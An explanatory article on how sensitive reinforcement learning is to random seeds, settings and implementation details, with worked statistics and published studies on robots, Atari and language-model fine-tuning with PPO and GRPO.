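# Seed and hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning, and whether it carries over to fine-tuning large language models

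## How reinforcement learning works and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. In the 2010s it became known for neural networks that played Atari games and Go and controlled simulated robots. Developers of large language models now use it late in training to make answers more helpful or more often correct.

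Training of this kind uses random numbers at almost every step. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generators, and a *run* is one complete training of one model with one seed and one set of settings. In classic reinforcement learning, which here means training a network from random weights on non-language tasks, a second run with a different seed has often failed where the first succeeded. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that ten runs identical except for the seed could look as if they came from two different algorithms. Language models start from pretrained weights, so they may not be as sensitive to the seed.

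### Policy, reward and the policy gradient

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$ (situation). Here the rule is a neural network with weights $\theta$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the aim is to hold the room at 70°F. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

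Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so the quantity to maximize is the *return*, the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets it to 1. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the average return the policy would collect from state $s$. The *advantage* $A_t$ of an action is how much its return exceeds that average.

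To improve the policy one needs the gradient of the expected return with respect to $\theta$, and there is an obstacle: nobody has a formula for the environment that they could differentiate. The way round it is the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients. The log-probability of a whole episode is a sum of terms for the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's choices, and only the last of these contain $\theta$. The rest drop out, leaving the *policy gradient*:

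$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The update makes each sampled action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the difference.

Chance can enter through the actions an agent samples. In a toy example, a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and two actions, and picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, otherwise B. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.6. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The agent samples one action and takes a gradient step of size 1, using the raw reward in place of the advantage. If it samples A, $\theta$ rises by 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If it samples B, $\theta$ falls by 0.3 and the probability of A falls to 0.43. The average change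 in $\theta$ is +0.1, which favours the better action, but half the time the update makes B more likely than A. Two runs with different seeds can therefore have different policies after one step.

If we subtract the value of the state, 0.8, from each reward, drawing A gives $(1-0.8)\times 0.5 = +0.1$ and drawing B gives $(0.6-0.8)\times(-0.5) = +0.1$. The average move is the same as before, but the move no longer depends on which action we draw. Subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, which is why most algorithms include such a *baseline*.

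In real problems, no one knows the value function beforehand, so a second network, the *critic*, has to learn it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe the two usual training targets for the critic in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. One is the full observed return, which is right on average but noisy. The other is the next reward plus the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, which is less noisy but biased because that estimate may be wrong.

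### PPO and GRPO

The policy gradient holds only for data from the current policy (*on-policy* data). After one update the policy has changed and the data are, strictly, stale. Throwing them away is wasteful, and taking many steps on them can wreck the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, is a compromise. It takes several steps on each batch and tracks how far each action's probability has moved since the batch was fresh, through the ratio

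$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch. It then maximizes a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.10 when the agent sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises as the probability increases to 0.12 and is flat above that. If its advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability decreases to 0.08 and is flat below that. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient is still nonzero and moves it back.

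Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not prevent it from moving. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the overall distance between the old and new policies. All actions share the same weights, so an update that favours one action can push another action's ratio well outside the clipping range.

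Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, and scored the results on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without a clip or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because on one task training ended far below the random policy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Some restraint clearly helped, but it is harder to tell whether 0.2 is better than 0.1, because the published averages come with no measure of spread.

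PPO's critic is a burden when the policy is a large language model. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, it is typically as big as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the advantage is the reward relative to the group:

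$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, and the clipped ratio works as in PPO.

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58 (with $G$ as the divisor in the variance). If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers get the same reward, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason.

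When all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the prompt contributes no gradient from its rewards. Learning from hard prompts therefore depends on which answers the model happens to sample. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce no correct answer in a group of eight about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). Under one seed, training may reinforce a rare correct answer early, while under another the same prompt may provide nothing to learn from.

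### How a language model reaches this stage

Before applying reinforcement learning to a language model, developers pretrain it. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations that pair a prompt with a good response, using the same next-token objective.

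In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the standard formulation, the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the learned score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model is then trained, traditionally with PPO, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a final answer matches the known one or code passes its tests.

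The mix of training stages has changed quickly. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early template for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, then a short RLVR stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale RLVR the main part of training. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and distil them into one final model; Kimi K3 used nine specialists. "Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning" can therefore mean a small adjustment or a large part of training, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

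Most RLHF also includes a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are the same. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The penalty becomes very large if the policy puts weight on answers to which the frozen copy gives almost no probability, so it discourages gibberish that happens to fool the reward model. This is a different leash from PPO's clip: the clip refers to the policy of a moment ago, the penalty to a fixed starting point.

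Wang and colleagues describe how PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO instead keeps the penalty as a separate term in the objective. Lambert observes that many RLVR implementations switch it off. Evidence that RLHF is stable with the penalty is therefore only weak evidence that RLVR is stable without it.

### What a seed controls

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, and those numbers enter at different points in the two settings.

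| Source of chance | Classic reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning a language model | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The whole network | Only newly added parts, such as the critic's output layer; the pretrained weights are the same in every run | Yes |
| Environment | Random starts and transitions | Usually none for a single answer with a fixed checker; possible with tools or several turns | Yes, if the environment accepts one |
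| Actions | Exploratory moves | Sampled tokens | Yes, if the software is deterministic |
| Data order | Which stored experience enters each batch | Order of prompts and make-up of batches | Yes |
| Arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) | Tiny rounding differences | Tiny rounding differences | No |
| Hardware and library versions | Different results on different machines | Different results on different machines | No |

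Pretraining also depends on a random seed, but fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint all start from the result of one pretraining run. Runs that share a reward model likewise depend on the result of one reward model training run. Comparing fine-tuning seeds therefore doesn't measure how much the results would vary with a different pretraining or reward model seed.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, and trained it on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps. With everything fixed, five runs produced identical learning curves. They then let one source of chance vary at a time, with five runs for each. The standard deviation of the final score was 44% of the mean when the initial weights varied,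 38% when the environment was randomized, 17% when the exploratory moves varied and 7% when the batches varied.

Ordinary nondeterministic GPU arithmetic, with every seed held constant, gave 12%. Many processor operations do not guarantee the same rounding each time. A small rounding difference eventually changes one action, after which the agent sees different states and the two runs train on different data. The deterministic program also gave different curves on two machines with different processors, operating systems and library versions.

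Five runs per group is a small sample for estimating a spread, so the ranking above is tentative. The difference between initial weights and GPU arithmetic was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between initial weights and exploratory moves was not significant. The experiment does show that runs with the same seed can produce different results.

The 12% figure comes from one Atari game and can't be used to estimate the effect in language models. The same mechanism does apply to them, since they run on the same kind of hardware and also train on their own output. Large training systems add another source of chance that a seed doesn't control, which is delay in synchronizing weights between machines. These systems often generate answers on one set of machines while updating the weights on another, and Lambert notes that such delays can leave the two sets with different weights.

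### Four kinds of trouble, and how to split the variance

*Brittleness* means large changes in outcome from small changes in seed, settings or code. The term covers several phenomena with different remedies, and a noisy test can make training look brittle when it isn't.

*Seed variance* is the spread of final results between runs that differ only in their seed. *Sensitivity to settings and code* is how much results change when a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate or batch size) or an implementation detail changes. *Training collapse* is a fall in performance from which a run does not recover. *Evaluation noise* is the spread in scores across repeated tests of one finished model.

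Collapse is easy to confuse with ordinary seed variance because a single collapsed run can greatly increase the standard deviation. Five runs that score 60, 61, 59, 60 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 25 points, even though four of them are within two points of each other. Running more seeds would measure how often runs collapse, but preventing collapse requires a change to the training.

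Evaluation noise and seed variance mix in every published score. If each run gets one test, and the randomness of the test is independent of that of training, then

$$\text{measured variance} = \text{seed variance} + \text{evaluation noise}$$

with both terms on the right expressed as variances, the second averaged over runs. Testing each model $m$ times and taking the mean divides the second term by $m$ and leaves the first alone.

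For language models, the second term can be larger. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 30-question mathematics test, its score varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points. If several training runs produce models of this quality and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the seed accounts for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 - 9.1^2}$, or about 4 points. Most of the variation between runs would therefore come from the test. Averaging 16 evaluations per model would cut the test noise to 2.3 points. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this problem in their deterministic games by testing every network from the same 100 starting positions with no randomness in its moves, so any difference in score came from the networks themselves.

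### What it would mean for the lessons to transfer

People who say the lessons of classic reinforcement learning do or do not apply to language models may be referring to any of three claims.

One claim is that seeds change the outcome greatly, so training the same model again with the same settings but a different seed may give a much better or much worse result. Testing this takes many runs that differ only in their seed, with enough evaluation of each to separate the variance between runs from the variance in the evaluation itself.

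Success can also depend on a narrow set of settings or code details, even when the seed hardly matters. For example, all runs might do about equally well at one learning rate and fail in the same way when it is doubled. Seed variance is then close to zero at both rates, but the method is still fragile. The evidence for this kind of sensitivity comes from sweeps over settings and comparisons between implementations.

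The last is that a few runs cannot support a comparison between two methods. This depends on how much runs vary relative to the difference someone wants to detect, so it can be true even when training is quite stable. Suppose runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new method is truly 1 point better than an old one. With three runs of each, the standard error of the measured difference is about 1.6 points, and the worse method will come out ahead roughly a quarter of the time.

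## How much results differ between seeds in games and simulated robots

### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson and colleagues ran their ten-seed experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and is rewarded for running forwards. They trained it with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. A two-sample t-test, averaged over all of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

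The t-statistic is the difference between two group means divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both groups come from the same distribution. Here they do, since only the seeds differ, so the result is a false positive and is useful for showing how easily false positives arise.

That depends on how the researchers chose the groups. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues write only that they "split the trials into two sets of 5". *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, a workshop paper by an overlapping team (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), reports the same t and p values to four decimal places, so the two papers evidently describe one experiment and don't count as independent evidence. Islam and colleagues write that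 they averaged the groups "randomly" and that they wanted to find out whether regrouping runs could produce a significant difference, so it is unclear whether they tried one split or several.

Picking the split by score would greatly change the result. With ten typical draws from a normal distribution, comparing the best five with the worst five gives a t of about 4.2 and a p of about 0.003. A permutation test ranks the observed split among all 126 possible splits, so its p-value can't be below 1/126, or about 0.008. Any smaller p-value relies on the t-test's assumption that scores are normally distributed. The published t and p are also hard to interpret together, because a single t-test on two groups of five with t = −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002. The published values are averages over many points in training, and an average of p-values is not the p-value of any one test.

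If the authors made one random split, they got a very unusual one. If they picked it, the experiment shows that ten runs varied enough for a selective researcher to manufacture a difference, but not how often an honest researcher would be misled. Selection was a concern at the time. Henderson and colleagues note that some published papers reported only the best few of several runs, and Islam and colleagues found that rllab, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, included code that searches for the best seed. The same comparison on Hopper, a one-legged robot, gave p = 0.18 for two groups of five runs, so the effect did not appear on every task.

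Henderson and colleagues ran PPO five times on HalfCheetah and got a mean final score of 2201 with a standard error of 323. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the standard deviation between runs was $323 \times \sqrt{5}$, or about 722, which is a third of the mean. On Hopper, the same algorithm with the same network scored 2790 with a standard error of 62, which implies a standard deviation of about 139, or 5% of the mean. Seed variance thus depends on both the algorithm and the task, and a figure from one robot can be several times too high or too low for another.

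### Runs that fail outright

A standard deviation can also hide whether the runs split into successes and failures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay he wrote while working at Google, Irpan (2018) describes reimplementing a published algorithm called Normalized Advantage Function. He tested it on Pendulum, which has a single joint and a reward that rises steadily as the pendulum nears the upright position. After fixing all the bugs, he ran ten seeds. Seven runs learned the task and three did not, a 30% failure rate that he wrote "counts as working."

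Three failures in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 60%. The example is still informative because the task is so easy. Irpan complained that when a run scores no better than chance, he can't tell whether the code has a bug, the settings are wrong or the seed was unlucky.

His second example comes from *VIME* (2016), which tested a bonus that rewards an agent for exploring. Irpan reproduces a plot of results on HalfCheetah over ten seeds, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The bottom of the band is close to zero reward, so he concludes that about a quarter of the runs failed. To make exploration hard, *VIME* used a modified HalfCheetah with sparse rewards, where the agent gets nothing until it has already done something right. The failure rate is therefore evidence about difficult exploration problems. The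 ordinary HalfCheetah rewards any forward speed, so it should produce fewer complete failures.

Irpan's third example comes from Lanctot and colleagues (2017), who trained pairs of agents to play laser tag against each other and repeated the training with five seeds. Agents that had trained together learned to approach and shoot each other. That behaviour broke down when the researchers paired agents from different runs, although the runs differed only in their seed. Each agent had apparently learned to play against one particular partner, and its score against that partner would not show this.

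### One trained agent, many games

Some of the difference between runs can come from how the trained agents are tested. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Let's Play Again*. They trained three policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, on five Atari games with ten seeds per game. They then had each trained agent play its game 100 times, which gave a distribution of scores for each agent instead of a single number.

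In one of the cases the researchers plot, all ten agents had nearly the same distribution of scores. Someone who played only a few games with each agent would have seen ten different averages and might have blamed the seed, even though the agents were about equally good. In Space Invaders, however, the pooled scores of the ten agents formed two peaks, which suggests real differences between seeds.

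On the game Q\*bert, even a single agent trained with the A2C algorithm had scores that clustered around two values. The mean was 2425, but few games ended near that score. For PPO on Breakout, the mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 100 points, so individual scores varied widely even though the mean was estimated precisely. Clary and colleagues recommend running many test games per agent, which takes far less compute than training more agents.

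Their histograms show both kinds of variation but don't put a number on each. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measures each kind in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks, by testing the same trained networks several times. It compares a network with memory (an LSTM) to one without (an MLP). Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the LSTM and 37% for the MLP. The MLP's share was larger because its runs learned almost identically, which made the total variance small, and not because its test was much noisier.

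The noise mattered more when the researchers converted scores into a yes-or-no judgment of whether a run had learned the task. Retesting the same saved networks with new random numbers changed that judgment for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. A count of "successful seeds" can therefore be unreliable even when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

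Once the spread between runs is known, one can calculate how many runs it takes to compare two methods. Suppose each method gets $n$ runs, scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true difference between the methods is $\delta$. The standard error of the measured difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

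$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For PPO on HalfCheetah, $\sigma$ is about 722. To detect a difference of 500 points, which is 23% of the mean score, takes

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 722^2}{500^2} \approx 32.7$$

or 33 runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting 250 points takes 131 runs per method. With the five runs that Henderson and colleagues used, the chance of detecting a true 500-point difference is below 20%, and the difference would have to be nearly 1,300 points to give an 80% chance. On Hopper, where the standard deviation was 139, the formula asks for only two runs per method to detect 500 points, although its normal approximation is no longer reliable at such small numbers.

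The estimate of 33 runs is rough because it relies on a standard deviation calculated from five runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is about 430 to 2,080, which corresponds to 12 to about 270 required runs.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five seeds on HalfCheetah, both running the same code for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience. Two statistical tests both indicated a difference between the groups. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. The second test used the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the observed runs with replacement, recalculates the average each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. The interval for the difference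 ran from 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero.

Henderson and colleagues' single split doesn't establish a rate, so Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group and a nominal error rate of 5%, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap about 10% of the time. A researcher who uses five seeds, doesn't select among them and applies Welch's test will therefore get false positives at close to the nominal rate, but faces a greater risk of missing a real improvement.

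Their second comparison illustrates that risk. One DDPG variant explored by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to its network's parameters. With five seeds each, they scored 3523 and 4905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Colas and colleagues calculated that a true difference of this size would escape the test 51% of the time with five runs per variant, and 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs each, the means were 3690 and 5323 and p fell to 0.0037. (Their calculation uses a one-sided test, which needs somewhat fewer runs than the formula above.)

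They also warn against planning an experiment from a small pilot. The standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed results is on average 6% below the true value, and an estimate 40% too low is not rare. In their example, an error of that size would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs per method when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. In the HalfCheetah example, 20 pilot runs of each method would already take over half as much computation as the full study.

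### Published comparisons that changed

Most papers compare algorithms by an overall score across many games, so errors in the individual game scores affect the overall score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. A score of 0 matches a random player, and 1 matches an average human. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs per game, averaged the scores for each game, and reported the median of those averages.

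The researchers trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what papers with fewer runs might have reported. The median varied so much that reliable comparisons took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%.

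The median of a few runs was also biased, meaning it was wrong on average as well as noisy. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average improvement over another algorithm, DrQ(ε), which was 0.08.

Running every algorithm 100 times takes more computation than most groups can manage. Even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time under the older, longer protocol. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the *interquartile mean* to make better use of small samples. They pool the scores of all runs on all games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 8, the ordinary mean is 1.3, mostly because of the 8, while the interquartile mean is 0.35. The median is also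 0.35, but a median depends only on the one or two middle values, and nearly half of the games could score zero without affecting it. The interquartile mean uses half of the scores, so it varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next.

They estimate uncertainty with a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game. Five runs on one game are too few to resample usefully, but five runs on each of 26 games provide 130 scores. In their tests, the confidence intervals were accurate with about ten or more runs per game and too narrow with three.

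Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to published results and found one clear reversal. The paper that introduced the CURL algorithm reported that it was better than an older one, DER. But that paper used maximum scores, whereas the usual practice is to report performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues used maximum scores for DER too, it far exceeded CURL's published figures, and the 100-run comparison strongly favoured DER. They also found that DER may be better than OTR, contrary to the published figures.

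Other claims became doubtful without being reversed. Researchers had reported a better median for the algorithm M-IQN than for Rainbow on the full Atari benchmark, but the two confidence intervals overlapped heavily. So did those of C51 and DQN, although researchers generally considered C51 much better. On six robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game.

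Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms perform equally well, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a proper comparison needs an interval for the difference in scores. The results still show that the original papers, most of which used three to ten runs, had not established the rankings they claimed.

The interquartile mean can obscure how often training fails. If 30 of 100 runs on one task fail completely, discarding the lowest and highest quarters leaves only five failures among the remaining 50 runs, so the interquartile mean is close to the score of a successful run. Although it is a good measure for ranking algorithms across many tasks, it is a poor guide for someone who has to train a single agent and use it.

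### Results from 2026

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much results vary between seeds. They trained PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, on 59 simulated robot tasks with 100 seeds per task. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. This happens to match Irpan's 2018 rate, but with 100 runs the 95% confidence interval is much narrower, at about 22–40%.

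The failures formed a separate peak near zero, outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean that plots usually shade. Many other tasks also had lopsided or two-peaked distributions, and a standard test rejected normality for about two-thirds of them. The sample-size formula is still a reasonable guide when it gives 30 or more runs, because averages of that many runs are usually close to normal. But a mean and standard deviation from five runs can badly misrepresent a task with such a distribution.

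Tanaka and Mahmood instead report the gap between the 5th- and 95th-percentile runs as a share of the task's score range. They added two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, and two that play Atari games, DQN and Rainbow, again with 100 seeds each.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Spread, whole of training | Spread, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 robot tasks | 29% | 33% |
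| SAC | 21 robot tasks | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 21 robot tasks | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 21 robot tasks | 18% | 17% |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 17% | 24% |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 14% | 21% |

In their experiments, the largest spread for ordinary image classifiers, which learn from fixed labelled data, was 5%. Even TD-MPC's spread was about twice that. The robot averages leave out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored poorly even in its 95th-percentile run, because runs that all fail have a misleadingly small spread. The figures therefore describe tasks that the algorithms can learn at least some of the time.

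Even when results vary widely between seeds, a few seeds can be enough to tell two algorithms apart if the difference between them is large. Rainbow's 5th-percentile runs, for example, scored higher on average than DQN's 95th-percentile runs. Most papers report smaller improvements, which take many seeds to detect.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) separated the seed from other sources of chance more strictly. Their software runs the Gazebo robot simulator in the same process as the learning program, whereas the usual setup passes messages between separate programs, with delays that vary from run to run. They trained a simulated quadrotor to hover using PPO, and tested each saved network on the same 20 episodes with no randomness in its actions.

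Five runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, identical saved network weights and a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had a mean final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. Since repeated runs with the same seed were identical, the seed must have caused all of this variation. Haridevan and colleagues call the dispersion substantial, though it is well below the 33% for PPO on HalfCheetah. With only five runs, the true figure could be from about 4% to 20%. The researchers also kept the environment's own seed fixed, and varying it too might widen the spread.

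The experiment also shows the limits of deterministic software. Such software lets others repeat a run exactly, which helps in finding bugs, but a different seed can still give a different result. Agarwal and colleagues made the same objection to proposals that researchers agree on fixed seeds. A fixed seed may happen to favour one algorithm, and results from it don't show how the others would do under a different seed.

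*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, reports how uncertainty falls as seeds are added, using 20 seeds on each of eight environments. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear for most of training.

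*CRAX* concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Each extra seed does narrow the confidence interval by less than the one before, but five seeds may still be too few to compare methods. If the 22% comes from an ordinary t interval, the standard deviation between runs is about 18% of the mean. By the formula above, five runs per method would then reliably detect only differences of 30% or more.

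Some recent work finds a smaller spread. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied four algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to reach goals using only a fixed set of recorded data. It describes seed variance as "small across the board", with averages between 0.0025 and 0.0043 in its four environments. Those are variances of a success rate between 0 and 1, so the standard deviations are about 5 to 7 percentage points. This is far less severe than the outright failures on Pendulum, and it supports the paper's conclusion that seeds do not explain the large differences it found between settings. The spread still matters when comparing two similar methods, because with a standard deviation of 6 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 23 runs per method.

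## How much results depend on settings and code in games and simulated robots

### Network size and reward scale

Changing the settings can lower scores far more than changing the seed. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah with small networks (two hidden layers of 64 units each), then changed one setting at a time. They trained every version for two million time steps on the same five seeds. The table gives mean final scores and standard errors.

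| PPO version | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Default: layers of 64 and 64, tanh activation | 2790 ± 62 | 2201 ± 323 |
| Policy network with layers of 400 and 300 | 61 ± 33 | −1180 ± 444 |
| Policy network with layers of 100, 50 and 25 | 2592 ± 196 | 1314 ± 340 |
| Policy network with ReLU activation | 2695 ± 86 | 2971 ± 364 |
| Critic with layers of 400 and 300 | 2704 ± 37 | 1523 ± 297 |
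| Critic with ReLU activation | 2687 ± 144 | 1288 ± 12 |

With the largest policy network, the agent learned almost nothing on Hopper, and on HalfCheetah its penalties for effort or for running backwards outweighed any forward progress. The drop in score was about six times its standard error on HalfCheetah and nearly forty times on Hopper, so unlucky seeds can't explain either. Enlarging the critic by the same amount made little difference on Hopper.

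The activation function, which transforms each unit's output, had less consistent effects. On HalfCheetah, replacing tanh with ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) seemed to help in the policy network and hurt in the critic. The improvement in the policy network was only 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

The same larger policy network improved DDPG's score on HalfCheetah from 4198 to 5579, so large networks are not always harmful. With PPO, Henderson and colleagues found that updates moved the large network's policy 33.5 times as far as the small one's, measured by KL divergence, which is a likely reason for the failure. The large network has 120,000 weights between its hidden layers and the small one about 4,100, so if each weight moves by a similar amount, the changes can add up to a much bigger change in behaviour. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a different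 learning rate or clipping range might compensate. The experiment therefore shows that the right value of one setting depends on the others, but it does not show that PPO fails with large networks in general.

They also tested the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays the best. The multiplier can still affect training, because the critic has to predict larger or smaller numbers and the gradients change with them. Papers that used DDPG often multiplied rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, changed the effect of the multiplier. The best multiplier was not consistent across tasks, so 0.1 may not work on a new robot, particularly as some tasks have rewards in the millions.

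### Three versions of one algorithm

Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network and the same listed settings.

| Implementation of TRPO | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

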